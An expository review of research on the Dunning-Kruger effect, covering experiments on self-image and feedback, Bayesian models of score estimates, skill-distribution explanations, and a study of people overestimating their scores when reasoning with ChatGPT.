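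Dunning argues that people's opinion of their skill changes how a task feels to them. Those who think they are skilled feel that they reach answers faster and with less struggle, and the questions seem more familiar to them. Clayton Critcher and Dunning tested this in studies published in 2009. In one, students rated their "social perception ability", took a test of it, and described how they had arrived at each answer, such as whether they knew it immediately or went back and forth. Students with a higher opinion of their ability reported an easier time, and those who reported an easier time thought they had got more questions right.

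In another study, researchers gave participants two equivalent history tests, describing one as a high-school test and the other as a graduate-school test. Participants said the "high-school" questions were more familiar and estimated that they had done better on them, though their scores on the two tests did not differ. The labels described the tests rather than the participants, so this is evidence that expectations affect experience, whether or not those expectations come from self-image.

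The most informative study repeated the experiment with "abstract reasoning" and "computer programming" as the two labels. About half the participants heard what the test measured before they started, and the rest heard it after they finished but before they estimated how they had done. The label changed only the estimates of people who heard it before the test.

This result helps with the earlier worry about the label. If participants had reasoned that programming tests are hard, or had thought it polite to be modest about programming, they could have done so just as easily when they heard the label after the test. The result is also hard to reconcile with any theory in which people average their prior opinion with their impression of the test, since the order of the two doesn't affect an average. But this is a single experiment with a single pair of labels, and people who have just finished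 a test may already have settled on a rough score before they hear what the test was for.

### Planting a belief with feedback

Relabelling a test switches people between opinions they already hold of themselves, but other researchers have tried to create such an opinion from scratch. In *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence* (Van Marcke, 2024), students did three simple visual tasks, such as deciding whether a field of 80 dots had more red or more blue. Each task began with 120 practice trials, and after every 24 trials the students saw a fake score that supposedly compared them with earlier participants. Each student got mostly good scores on one task, average scores on another and mostly bad scores on the third. One of the five scores in both the good and bad series was average, to keep the feedback believable.

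Participants then did 216 more trials of the same task without feedback, and after each one rated their confidence on a six-point scale where 4 meant "maybe correct" and 5 meant "probably correct". The 48 people in the analysis had an average confidence of 4.79 after good feedback, 4.64 after average feedback and 4.41 after bad feedback. Their accuracy did not change. The effect on confidence faded a little but remained in the last 72 trials.

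A second experiment, with 47 people, used honest feedback but varied the difficulty of the practice. Participants got 95% of the easy practice trials right, 79% of the middle ones and 60% of the hard ones. On the main trials, which were equally difficult for everyone, confidence averaged 4.88, 4.86 and 4.64, again with no difference in accuracy. Almost all of the effect came from hard practice lowering confidence, and easy practice barely raised it. An explanation of the Dunning-Kruger effect needs beliefs that raise people's estimates, and only the first experiment gives much support for that.

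Van Marcke and her colleagues explain the result with a model of quick decisions. A person collects noisy evidence about the dots until she has enough to choose. Her confidence depends on how often she thinks that much evidence leads to a right answer, which in turn depends on how good she thinks she is at the task. Two people with the same evidence can therefore differ in confidence. The model separates how fast someone actually picks up evidence from how fast she believes she does, and changing only the believed rate accounts for the results. This fits Dunning's view that self-image acts while people are doing the task.

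These ratings are for single answers, but the Dunning-Kruger effect is about whole tests. Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*. In two experiments, with 230 and 278 people, participants played games in which they judged whether a bush held more raspberries or blackberries, or remembered which fruits had been on it. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right. An "auditor" reported truthfully whether some of the answers were right, but in some blocks he checked mostly right answers and in others mostly wrong ones.

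At the end of each block, participants estimated how well they had done. In both experiments, their estimates were about 1.8 standard deviations higher in the blocks with mostly good news, although accuracy was the same. Confidence in individual answers did not differ between the two kinds of block in the first experiment and was only slightly higher with good news in the second.

The size of this effect can mislead because the auditor's reports were evidence about the block that people were rating. A player who heard "correct" most of the time had a fairly good reason to think she was doing well. A better test of self-image is whether the effect carries over to another task. Feedback on the berry game did change people's confidence early in a later memory game, but the change was small, between one and two hundredths on the researchers' scale.

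Katyal and colleagues also found that people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression gave less weight to the moments when they felt sure of an answer, although they responded to the auditor as much as anyone. This may explain how a low opinion of oneself can persist despite good performance. The experiments did not test whether a high opinion persists despite bad performance in the same way.

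### Whether weak performers have more inflated beliefs

All of these experiments show that people's beliefs about their own ability affect their score estimates, but they compare groups of similar skill, while the Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference between people of different skill. Self-image can explain the effect only if weak performers' beliefs about their ability are further above the truth than strong performers' beliefs are.

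This explanation can hold even if weak performers don't think more highly of themselves than strong performers do. It only requires people's opinions of themselves to be loosely related to their skill, because the same arithmetic applies to those opinions as to estimates of test scores. Dunning cites several reviews that found a weak to modest relation.

The 1999 studies can't confirm this for their own students. The bottom quartiles rated their general ability at around the 62nd percentile, but they did so after taking the test, and their impression of it may have shaped the rating. Confirming it would require self-ratings that people give before they see any questions. Those ratings would have to be compared with a measure of skill other than the test whose score people go on to estimate, so that the same score isn't used twice.

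Tournament chess players have Elo ratings, public numbers that rise and fall with their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players in 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for nearly 19 years on average. They claimed an ability that was, on average, 89 points above their rating. By the standard Elo formula, a player who really was 89 points better than her rating would score about 62% against opponents with that rating. According to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence*, weaker players overrated themselves most, and stronger players judged themselves more accurately.

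That comparison also uses the same measure both to rank players and to calculate their error, but ratings build up over many games, which should make this a smaller problem than it is with one exam. The survey is decent evidence that weaker players hold more inflated beliefs even when they have precise feedback. But it covered beliefs about ability, not about performance on a test, so it doesn't show whether those beliefs distort score estimates.

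An inflated self-image may itself come from failing to notice errors. A student who has unknowingly followed a false grammar rule for ten years would naturally think her grammar is good. In that case the self-image explanation and the metacognitive explanation describe two stages of one process. Relabelling a test can't show whether this happens, because it only changes which belief people use to estimate their scores, not how they formed that belief.

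### How much of the gap belief explains

Changing the test's name moved percentile estimates by 12 points, and the weakest students in 1999 overrated themselves by about 50. How much of that 50-point gap self-image explains depends on how differently participants rated their reasoning and their programming, so dividing 12 by 50 doesn't give the answer. If they rated themselves 40 points higher at reasoning, each point of self-rating moved the estimate by 0.3 points, and a prior belief 50 points too high would add 15 points to a weak student's estimate. If the two self-ratings were only 15 points apart, each point moved the estimate by 0.8, and the same belief would add 40. Self-image would then explain about 30% of the gap in the first case and about 80% in the second.

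Dunning's own work points to at least one source of inflated estimates that is probably separate from self-image. Williams and Dunning went back to the results of 140 students who had attempted ten Wason puzzles in 1999 and picked out those who had answered all ten in exactly the same way. Of these, 28 had used the right method and solved every puzzle, and eight had used a wrong method and solved none. The 28 thought they had solved 8.9 puzzles on average, and the eight thought 8.3. The other 29 students in the bottom quartile did almost as badly as the eight, but they must have guessed only about 4.7 on average, since the quartile as a whole guessed 5.5. People who follow a rule consistently seem to feel that they are right, even when the rule is wrong.

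The eight students also rated their general ability fairly high, at the 68th percentile, so perhaps they were confident people to begin with. A further experiment makes that less likely to be the whole story. Participants searched for the name "Nina" hidden in Al Hirschfeld's caricatures. A computer uncovered the squares of each drawing in the same order every time for some participants and in a changing order for others. Both groups did equally well, but the people with the fixed order thought they had done better.

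In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned the actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with the other players, and their memory of past results was unbiased. They still predicted better results than they got, in a Dunning-Kruger pattern, and the feedback did not correct this. So an inflated idea of one's standing isn't necessary for the pattern. Expecting a good session is arguably a prior belief too, but it is a belief about that session, and an accurate self-image did not correct it. These were also predictions, and players have much more information about their results after a session than before it.

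An experiment could measure how much of the weak performers' overestimate comes from self-image. Researchers would sort people by skill with one test, then use fake feedback like Van Marcke's to give half of the weak group and half of the strong group a low opinion of their ability. Everyone would then take a second test and estimate their scores. If the weak performers with a low opinion of themselves no longer overestimated their scores, self-image would account for the overestimate. If they still thought they had got many more answers right than they had, some of the overestimate would have to come from how they judge their own answers.

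## Prior belief or blindness to error: a model tested on 7,000 people

Researchers can test how much self-image distorts people's score estimates by changing it in an experiment. They can also model how an inflated self-image and poor insight into one's errors would each distort the estimates, then see which version better matches people's actual estimates. Jansen and colleagues did this with two large samples. People in their model reason well but can still badly overestimate themselves.

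### A sensible estimate after a bad score

Suppose a student answers ten logic questions, gets two right, and wants to know how good she is at logic. Ten questions are a small sample, and she may have had a bad day. Years of schoolwork have also convinced her that she gets about 70% of such questions right. If she trusts that belief as much as she would trust ten earlier results, she can count it as seven right answers out of ten. Adding the new result gives her 9 right answers out of 20, so she puts her ability at 45%.

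The belief she started with is her prior, and the rule for combining a prior with new evidence is Bayes' rule. For a prior worth ten questions and a test of ten questions, it comes down to this:

estimate = (10 × prior + number right) ÷ 20

The table gives the result for two priors and two scores. Errors are in percentage points, measured against the actual score.

| Prior | Estimate after 2 out of 10 | Error | Estimate after 8 out of 10 | Error |
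| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% right | 45% | +25 | 75% | −5 |
| 50% right | 35% | +15 | 65% | −15 |

With either prior, the low scorer overestimates their score and the high scorer underestimates theirs, because the estimate always falls between the prior and the score. As in the earlier regression example, a prior of 50% makes the two errors equal, and an inflated prior makes the low scorer's error larger. But here the regression happens in the student's reasoning rather than in the researcher's measurements.

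A stronger prior makes the line flatter. If the 70% prior were worth 30 questions, the two students would put themselves at 57.5% and 72.5%. On the psychology exam that Ehrlinger and her colleagues studied, guesses rose by only about 0.2 points for each point students scored. A prior would have to be worth four times as much as the whole exam to produce that slope by itself. A more natural explanation is that the exam gave the students weak evidence, because many of them could not tell which of their answers were right.

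### Moore and Healy's earlier account

The idea that sensible reasoning could produce overconfidence predates the 2021 model. Healy and Moore's *Bayesian overconfidence* (2007) derived several known patterns of overconfidence from a simple Bayesian model, without assuming a built-in bias. Moore and Healy set out the full account in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

In this model, a quiz taker expects a certain score before she begins. Afterwards she has a gut feeling about how she did. The feeling is right on average but noisy, so her best estimate lies between it and her earlier expectation. If the quiz was harder than she expected, she will overestimate her score, and if it was easier, she will underestimate it. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to what she expected. After a hard quiz she overestimates her own score, overestimates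 theirs by more, and concludes that she did worse than they did. This explains why hard tests push raw-score and percentile estimates in opposite directions.

Moore and Healy tested the account on 82 students, each of whom took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. The students averaged 8.86 on the easy quizzes and estimated 8.64. They averaged 0.71 on the hard ones and estimated 1.50, and their estimates for the medium ones were almost exactly right. The direction of the errors fits the account, but the errors are small. Estimates rose by almost 0.9 points for each point of difference between the easy and hard quizzes, compared with about 0.2 among the students on the psychology exam. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares quizzes and the second compares people. Still, people usually know when they don't know a piece of trivia, and a prior has little effect on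 their estimates when the evidence is that good.

The theory requires only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they saw, so they don't have to follow Bayes' rule exactly.

### The terms of the 2021 model

Jansen and colleagues added a term for how well people judge each of their own answers. Their model starts from a formula that test designers use to estimate students' ability. Each person has an ability and each question has a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

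chance of knowing the answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. On a multiple-choice test people also get some answers right by luck, so the model adds a guessing term, which is one in five for questions with five options:

chance of being right = 0.2 + 0.8 × chance of knowing the answer

The last part is the error parameter, written ε. It is the probability that someone is mistaken about whether a given answer of hers was right:

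chance of believing she is right = (1 − ε) × chance of being right + ε × chance of being wrong

Suppose one student got 2 out of 10 questions right, another got 8, and each misjudges four answers in ten (ε = 0.4). On average, the first will recognise 1.2 of her right answers and mistake 3.2 of her wrong ones for right, so she will think she got 4.4. The second will think she got 5.6. Their scores differ by six questions, but their estimates differ by only about one. At an ε of 0.5 the estimates are the same, because the students' judgments carry no information about which answers are right.

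In the model, the less a person can trust her impression of her answers, the more she relies on her prior, a bell curve over possible abilities. To predict people's estimates of their own scores, Jansen and colleagues computed the ability that a reasonable person would infer from each possible score and converted it into an expected number of right answers.

The simpler version of the model gives everyone the same ε. The other version lets ε fall as the score rises, which puts Kruger and Dunning's explanation into a formula:

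ε = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ number of questions)

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the curve of estimates against scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior mean | How able people think they are before the test | Raises or lowers the whole curve |
| ε | How often people misjudge an answer of theirs | Flattens the curve as it grows |
| α | How much worse low scorers are at judging their answers | Bends the curve, lifting estimates at the bottom |
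| Spread of the prior | How open people are to changing their opinion | Flattens the curve when it is narrow, much as a high ε does |

### A person who knows which answers are right

When ε is zero, a person always knows which of her answers are right. The model still predicts that low scorers will overestimate themselves and high scorers will underestimate themselves, which is puzzling because she could just count her correct answers. Moore and Healy likewise noted that, in their own model, a quiz taker who saw her score without error, and knew that she did, would report it correctly.

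The puzzle arises because the 2021 model calculates a different quantity from the one participants were asked to estimate. It infers a person's ability from her results, works out how often someone of that ability would correctly answer a question of average difficulty, and multiplies by the number of questions. This would be a good way to predict her score on another test like this one, but the researchers had asked participants how many questions they had just got right. So the zero-error version, like the worked example with the two students, describes a forecast or an opinion of one's own skill, not a report on a finished test.

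Prior belief cannot fully replace imperfect insight as an explanation of raw-score estimates. A prior can distort someone's estimate of her score on a test she has just taken only if she is unsure how many answers were right. All sides in this debate assume some uncertainty of this kind, but they disagree about whether low scorers have more of it than other people, or are less aware of it.

*Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an earlier conference paper by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2018), came close to testing the case where people know without error which answers they got right. In its first experiment, 93 people did 20 difficult logic problems, and about half of them were told after each problem whether they had got it right. Their final estimates of their scores correlated with their actual scores at .89, compared with .44 for the others. Even so, the people given feedback, who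 could have kept count, got 9.6 right on average but estimated 8.3.

The model fitted this group best with an ε of zero and a pessimistic prior. The pessimistic prior is doubtful, because the scores these people predicted before the test had a correlation of only .03 with their final estimates. They may have lost count instead. Among the people who got no feedback, the correlation was .67, so their final estimates followed their expectations more closely than their results. That fits the experiment on test labels, in which people's opinion of their ability shaped their estimates when they had little other information.

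### The two large studies

For the 2021 paper, Jansen and colleagues repeated Kruger and Dunning's 1999 grammar and logic studies, using the closest match to the original questions that Kruger and Dunning could supply. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 3,515 people in the grammar study and 3,543 in the logic study. Some people may have taken part in both. Participants in each study answered 20 questions with five options each, then estimated how many they had got right.

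The samples had to be this large because the two versions of the model differ mainly at very low and very high scores, which few people get. Simulations based on pilot data suggested that even a study of 4,000 people would favour the version in which low scorers have worse insight only 82% to 85% of the time. The usual graph of four quartiles doesn't help distinguish the versions, because both pass through its four points almost equally well.

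The table shows the best fit for each version. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a score for comparing models. A closer fit lowers it and extra parameters raise it, so lower is better. Squared error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and each person's estimate, summed over all participants.

| | Grammar | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score; average estimate | 10.17; 12.49 | 9.45; 10.86 |
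| **Same ε for everyone** | | |
| ε | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Prior mean | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| BIC | 19,303 | 19,847 |
| Squared error | 49,592 | 55,801 |
| **ε falls as score rises** | | |
| ε at a score of 0; at a score of 20 | 0.45; 0.35 | 0.50; 0.35 |
| Prior mean | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| BIC | 19,274 | 19,798 |
| Squared error | 49,073 | 54,912 |

The version with worse insight among the lowest performers fitted the data much better in both studies. The likelihood-ratio statistic for adding one parameter was 37 for grammar and 57 for logic, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. In both datasets a curve also fitted better than a straight line. Gignac and Zajenkowski had recommended looking for this kind of curve but found little sign of it in their own data.

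### How much better the winning version is

Letting insight vary with skill improved the fit only slightly, reducing the squared error by 1.0% in the grammar study and 1.6% in the logic study. The typical gap between the model's prediction and a person's estimate fell from 3.76 to 3.74 questions for grammar, and from 3.97 to 3.94 for logic. With thousands of participants, even a very small difference can be highly statistically significant.

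Neither version of the model predicts individual estimates well. Predicting the group's average estimate for every participant, regardless of score, would typically have missed by 3.91 questions in grammar and 4.05 in logic. The model is meant to describe the average estimate at each score, so its poor predictions for individuals are not a fault, but they do show how much people's estimates vary for reasons unrelated to their scores.

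The fitted values of ε support the same conclusion. In the grammar study, someone who scored 5 misjudges about 42% of her answers, and someone who scored 15 misjudges about 38%. For logic, the figures are about 46% and 39%. Pure guessing would give 50%, so in this model everyone is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and low scorers are slightly worse. Most of the flatness of the line comes from the error that everyone shares.

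The fitted priors were close to zero, which means that people believed their ability about matched the difficulty of an average question. The score this implies depends on whether one counts lucky guesses. A person with that ability expects to know the answers to 10 questions out of 20, or to get 12 right if she also expects to guess one in five of the others correctly. The actual averages were 10.2 and 9.5, so the priors were roughly accurate if guesses are left out and about two questions too high if they are included. The paper describes the conversion from ability to score without guessing, which supports leaving guesses out, but including them makes it much easier to see how a prior near zero could go with an average estimate of 12.5 in the grammar study.

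There are two further reasons to interpret the winning version cautiously. Jansen and colleagues point out that a more firmly held prior flattens the curve in nearly the same way as a higher ε does. They also apply their conclusion to the general ability to update beliefs on evidence, and the paper's title refers to "insensitivity to evidence", a broader claim than blindness to error. Low scorers might therefore notice their mistakes as well as anyone but be slower to change their opinion of themselves.

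The comparison also gave every participant the same prior, so it tested whether insight varies with skill but not whether the prior does. The researchers asked everyone to predict a score before the test, but they based the analysis only on the estimates people made afterwards. Refitting the model with each person's prediction as their prior would be a much sharper test of the self-image explanation.

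### The smaller study and its weaker verdict

In the 2018 paper's second experiment, 226 people took the hard logic test without feedback. The abstract reports "only weak support" for the version of the model in which the lowest scorers have worse insight. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 6.2, which passes the usual threshold, but the BIC scores were nearly tied. The text says the more complex version had the lower BIC, but the printed figures are 1282.26 for that version and 1281.60 for the simpler one.

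The two papers' estimates are nearly the same, although the papers appear to disagree. In the 2018 data, ε fell from 0.45 at the lowest score to 0.35 at the highest, exactly as in the later grammar study. The more complex version of the model reduced the squared error by 2.4%, slightly more than it did in 2021. The later study had a larger sample but did not find a larger effect.

The 2018 participants also underestimated themselves. They got 9.4 questions right on average but estimated 8.1, and the weakest showed only limited overconfidence. The model accounts for this with a lower prior. The questions came from a later, harder law school admission test than the one Kruger and Dunning used, so this may be another case of people being pessimistic about their results because the test seemed hard.

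### Rating each answer

A single estimate of one's score at the end of a test is a poor measure of insight, because someone can guess the right total by luck. Asking people how sure they are after every answer measures insight directly. McIntosh, Della Sala and two colleagues did this in *Skill and self-knowledge* with 151 students and graduates, most of them from the University of Edinburgh.

Participants solved puzzles by picking the missing piece of a pattern from two options. The first 48 puzzles measured their skill. They then solved 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Using separate puzzles for skill and for estimation error avoids the bias that comes from calculating both from the same answers.

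The researchers calculated two measures of insight. *Sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. *Efficiency* compares her sensitivity with the best possible given the information behind her answers. Someone who is unsure about half the puzzles can't know which of those she got right, so her sensitivity will be low. But her efficiency can still be perfect if she knows she was unsure.

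Sensitivity correlated strongly with performance (.66), while efficiency was unrelated to it. Weak performers were also less confident than strong ones. Both groups were about equally unsure of their wrong answers, but strong performers were much surer of their right ones. McIntosh and his colleagues concluded that poor performers are "appropriately humble" and that the data refute the dual burden.

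However, Kruger and Dunning predicted the sensitivity result, and low sensitivity with normal efficiency fairly describes the dual burden. The Edinburgh group replies that anyone with poor information would show this pattern, so we learn little about psychology from it. That may be so, but it would only make the dual burden unsurprising, not false.

The more serious question is whether low sensitivity causes the overestimates. The researchers tested this with a path analysis, which divides a correlation into the parts that run through different variables. For percentile estimates, the overall correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.54. The part that ran through test performance was −0.69, and the part through all the measures of insight and confidence was +0.15, which works slightly against the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The results for raw scores were similar after the researchers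 dropped the weakest paths.

This analysis is less decisive than it appears. Overestimation is a person's estimate minus her performance, so the subtraction nearly guarantees a strong negative path through performance. The analysis therefore leaves open Dunning's question of why estimates don't keep up with performance. Poor insight should also raise weak performers' estimates towards their prior and lower strong performers' estimates towards it, and a single path for the whole group averages those effects. People in this sample scored 77.5 on a 100-point scale and estimated 62.4, so better insight would mostly have raised their estimates, and a positive path is to be expected.

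The researchers also preferred a model with no insight measures, because it scored 2,748 on an index of fit (lower is better), while the model that included them scored 5,633. But the index is only meaningful for comparing models of the same data, and a model with fewer variables has less data to account for, so the gap isn't evidence either way.

Even with these objections, the study limits what the dual burden can explain. The puzzles produced the usual pattern, but the weak performers gave lower confidence ratings, so most of them seem to have known they were struggling. The design could not produce people who confidently follow a wrong rule, such as the eight students who failed every Wason puzzle in the same way. The Edinburgh group accepts that such people may be an exception.

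### Confidence in the estimate

In the 2024 exam study, *Unskilled and unaware*, the 653 students estimated their scores and then rated their confidence in those estimates on a five-point scale. Students who know they are bad at judging their results should give low ratings.

To some extent they did. The bottom quartile averaged 3.2 and the top quartile 3.9. Within the bottom quartile, though, the students with the least accurate estimates were the most confident in them, while in the top quartile the most accurate students were the most confident. The researchers took the weakest students' misplaced confidence as support for Kruger and Dunning.

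A simpler explanation for the same results is a general tendency to be sure of oneself, equally common among weak and strong students. In all four quartiles, students who gave higher estimates were more confident in them. Nearly every error in the bottom quartile was an overestimate, so higher estimates there were also less accurate. In the top quartile, where the average score was 89, large errors were mostly underestimates, so higher estimates tended to be more accurate. The same tendency would therefore link confidence to larger errors in the bottom quartile and smaller errors in the top. The link in the bottom quartile was also weak, with the size of the error accounting for only about 6% of the variation in confidence.

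Within each of the lower three quartiles, the students' actual exam scores did not predict their confidence. This is more consistent with the large fitted values of ε in the 2021 model than with a special deficit among the weakest students.

### People who answered with a chatbot's help

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave the 20 logic questions from the 2021 study to 246 people, who had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question. They got 12.98 questions right on average, compared with 9.45 for the people who had worked alone in 2021, but they thought they had got 16.50 right. They overestimated their scores by 3.5 questions, while the people who had worked alone overestimated theirs by 1.4.

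The study became known for a different result. *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Landymore, 2025) quotes the study's senior author, Robin Welsch, as saying that the effect "vanishes" with AI. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites the study as the main evidence that chatbots flatten the link between skill and confidence rather than exaggerate it. Koch suggests that users judge themselves by the polished output, which looks much the same whoever asked for it.

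The raw averages do not show the pattern vanishing.

| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 110 | 10.82 | 15.34 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.39 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.40 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.68 | 1.7 |

Fernandes and colleagues found that the lowest group overestimated itself significantly more than the highest group did, but argued that a bias shared by everyone could produce this difference. They then took a model that separates skill, shared bias and random noise in people's self-estimates, and fitted it to data from their own participants and the 2021 logic sample together. In that model, the effect was present among the people who had worked alone and absent among the chatbot users. So "vanishes" refers to a link between low skill and poor self-judgment, one proposed cause of the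 pattern, while the pattern itself remained. A second study, with 452 people and its own group working without AI, gave similar results.

The chatbot users' estimates look much like prior beliefs. Before starting, they expected to get an average of 15.96 of the 20 questions right with the AI's help, and afterwards they thought they had got 16.50. The lowest-scoring group predicted 15.49, scored 10.82, and then estimated 15.35, so they had learned almost nothing about how they were doing from answering the questions. Participants' confidence in each answer averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

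Their inflated belief seems to have been about the chatbot at least as much as about themselves. Before the test, they expected ChatGPT alone to get 16.5 questions right, and afterwards they raised their estimate to 17.7. ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. People with more technical knowledge of AI were, if anything, slightly worse at judging their own scores.

The overconfidence does not appear in every study of people who use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups, one without AI, predicted their scores on a six-question final test. All five groups underestimated their scores by half a question to one question, and the differences between groups were not significant.

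Using the chatbot also brought scores closer together. More than half of the participants in the first ChatGPT study scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher, so within each of the second, third and highest groups in the table, everyone has the same score. With so many people within two questions of each other, even someone with good insight into her own answers would find it hard to say how she ranked.

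## Crowding at the bottom: the distribution of skill as an explanation

People whose scores are close together have trouble ranking themselves, however well they judge their own answers. Krajč and Ortmann used this difficulty to explain the Dunning-Kruger effect in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?* (2007; published in a journal in 2008). They argued that weak performers judge themselves about as well as strong ones do, but have a harder time ranking themselves because so many other people are close to them in skill.

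### A class of 100

Suppose 100 people take a test with 25 questions. Forty of them get 5, 6 or 7 right (13, 14 and 13 people), and the other sixty are spread evenly from 8 to 19, with five people at each score. A woman who scored 5 has beaten nobody. If she thinks she scored 8 and knows the distribution of scores, she will believe she beat 40 people. A man who scored 15 has beaten 75 people, and if he knows the distribution but thinks he scored 18, he will believe he beat 90. Both overestimate their scores by three questions, but she overestimates her rank by 40 places and he overestimates his by 15.

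Crowding magnifies errors in both directions. Someone who scored 8 but thinks they scored 5 ranks themselves 40 places too low. The table shows the results if everyone is equally likely to guess three questions too high or three too low.

| Actual score | People beaten | Belief after guessing 3 too high | Belief after guessing 3 too low | Average error in places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 | +20 |
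| 8 | 40 | 55 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 15 | 75 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| 19 | 95 | 99 | 80 | −5.5 |

The lowest scorer overrates herself on average only because nobody can rank below last. When she underestimates her score, her estimated rank is still last, so these errors can't offset the ones that raise it. The person who scored 8 is just above the crowd at the bottom, so underestimating his score can lower his estimated rank by many places, and on average he underrates himself.

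If the same 100 people were spread evenly over the scores from 5 to 19, the woman who scored 5 would gain only 20 places by guessing 8, and her average error would be +10. Crowding doubles her error, but the error is upward because she can't rank herself below last place. In the crowded class, the lowest quarter overrates itself by about 15 places on average, compared with around 50 percentile points in the 1999 studies.

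### The model

Krajč and Ortmann's example has four levels of skill, with eight people at level 1 (the lowest), four at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4. Each person perceives their true level plus a random error. The error is zero with probability 0.30, one level up or down with probability 0.22 each, and two levels up or down with probability 0.13 each. The model excludes errors that would put someone below level 1 or above level 4, and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add to one.

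A person at level 1 therefore perceives the right level 46% of the time, one level too high 34% of the time and two levels too high 20% of the time, for an average error of +0.74 levels. By symmetry, the person at level 4 has an average error of −0.74. The average perceived level for the whole class rises from 1.73 to 2.12. (The paper prints 2.88 and 3.26, which look like the same averages with the levels numbered from the other end.)

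Sorting these fifteen people into quarters puts only people at level 1 in the bottom quarter. They can only err upwards, so they overrate themselves by 0.74 levels on average. The top quarter has one person at level 4, two at level 3 and part of someone at level 2. Most of them can err both ways, so they underrate themselves by only 0.30 levels on average. This matches the lopsided pattern of the 1999 studies, even though everyone here has equal insight. If every level had the same number of people, the errors at the two ends would be the same size.

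The skill-distribution explanation improves on the regression argument, which cannot raise a group's average self-estimate. Krueger and Mueller had to add the better-than-average effect to explain why the errors were lopsided, and Krajč and Ortmann objected that this effect itself needs explaining. In Krajč and Ortmann's model, a class overrates itself because most of its members are near the bottom of the skill range.

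The model works only if people take their impressions at face value. About 4.8 of the fifteen people perceive themselves to be at level 2, and 2.7 of them are really at level 1. A student who perceived herself to be at level 2, but knew that her class was crowded at the bottom and that her impressions were unreliable, should conclude that she was probably at level 1. So the unskilled in this model misjudge themselves more because they never attempt this inference than because it is too hard for them. They either don't know how skill is distributed in the class or don't think of using that knowledge. It is plausible that students who have just arrived at a university don't know the distribution.

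### Are Cornell students crowded at the bottom?

Kruger and Dunning's participants were Cornell undergraduates. When Krajč and Ortmann wrote, Cornell admitted 29% of its applicants, and they thought few applicants came from the lower half of high-school students. They inferred that nearly all Cornell students belong to the upper tail of the bell curve of talent. If a university admits only people above some point in that tail, many of its students will be just above the cut-off, with fewer at each higher level of talent.

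Krajč and Ortmann also argued that students had little information for judging their rank. The share of A grades at Cornell rose from 17.5% to 40% between 1965 and 2000, and an A is a poor guide to rank when so many students get one. Many of the participants were probably in their first year and had few college grades.

The weak step in this explanation is the one from talent to test scores. Admission selects people for general academic strength, and a group that is crowded just above a cut-off for that need not be crowded on a 20-question grammar test, where particular knowledge and luck also matter. The averages that Ehrlinger and colleagues give for four tests, three of them from 1999, allow a rough check. In the 8-4-2-1 class, the top quarter is nearly twice as far above the class average as the bottom quarter is below it. On the grammar test, the bottom quartile was 20.5 percentage points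 below the average and the top quartile 15.7 above it, so scores were more spread out at the bottom. On the college exam, the two distances were almost equal, at 15.7 and 15.8 points. On the Wason puzzles, many people solved almost none, but the whole top quartile had perfect scores, so scores were crowded at both ends.

Hunters at a shooting competition, who were not Cornell students, also overrated their scores on a firearms quiz. Krajč and Ortmann conjectured that such competitions attract people with a similarly lopsided distribution of skill, and that shooters lack a public rating, like Elo in chess, that would show them where they stand. The large survey of rated chess players is evidence against the second conjecture, because the players overrated themselves despite having ratings.

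### Tests against data

Krajč and Ortmann supported their argument with simulations. *How unaware are the unskilled?* (Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues, 2013) tested it against people's estimates in three studies. The four researchers included Dunning and Kruger, whose own explanation the argument challenged. They checked whether the data that show the Dunning-Kruger effect have the crowded distribution that the model needs, and whether the model reproduces the errors in a dataset that does have it.

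The model predicted the misjudgments of poor performers badly and those of top performers much better. Jansen and colleagues read the studies as a refutation because the studies showed that the model's statistical assumptions did not fit the 1999 data. Schlösser and colleagues also drew a conclusion they called paradoxical. If ordinary error near the top of the scale makes even good judges look modest, Kruger and Dunning may have underestimated how accurately top performers judge themselves. The rival model therefore supports the part of Kruger and Dunning's theory that says strong students judge their own work well.

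One of the model's inventors had already found it inadequate. Krajč's follow-up, *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?* (2008), which has the same main title as the original paper, studied about 50 students in a preparatory semester for a graduate economics programme in Prague. They predicted their scores on a microeconomics midterm in the first week and again just before the exam, and later predicted their final exam scores. The best prediction for each question won 500 Czech crowns, about five hours' average pay.

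Krajč took the actual distribution of exam scores, added random errors of every possible width, and looked for the width that best reproduced the distribution of the students' predictions. For all three predictions, the best width was the largest the model allowed, at which a student could misjudge her score by nearly half the scale in either direction. Even then, the simulated weak students overrated themselves only slightly, while the real ones did so far more. In the first week, the bottom quartile overestimated its score by 50 points out of 90.

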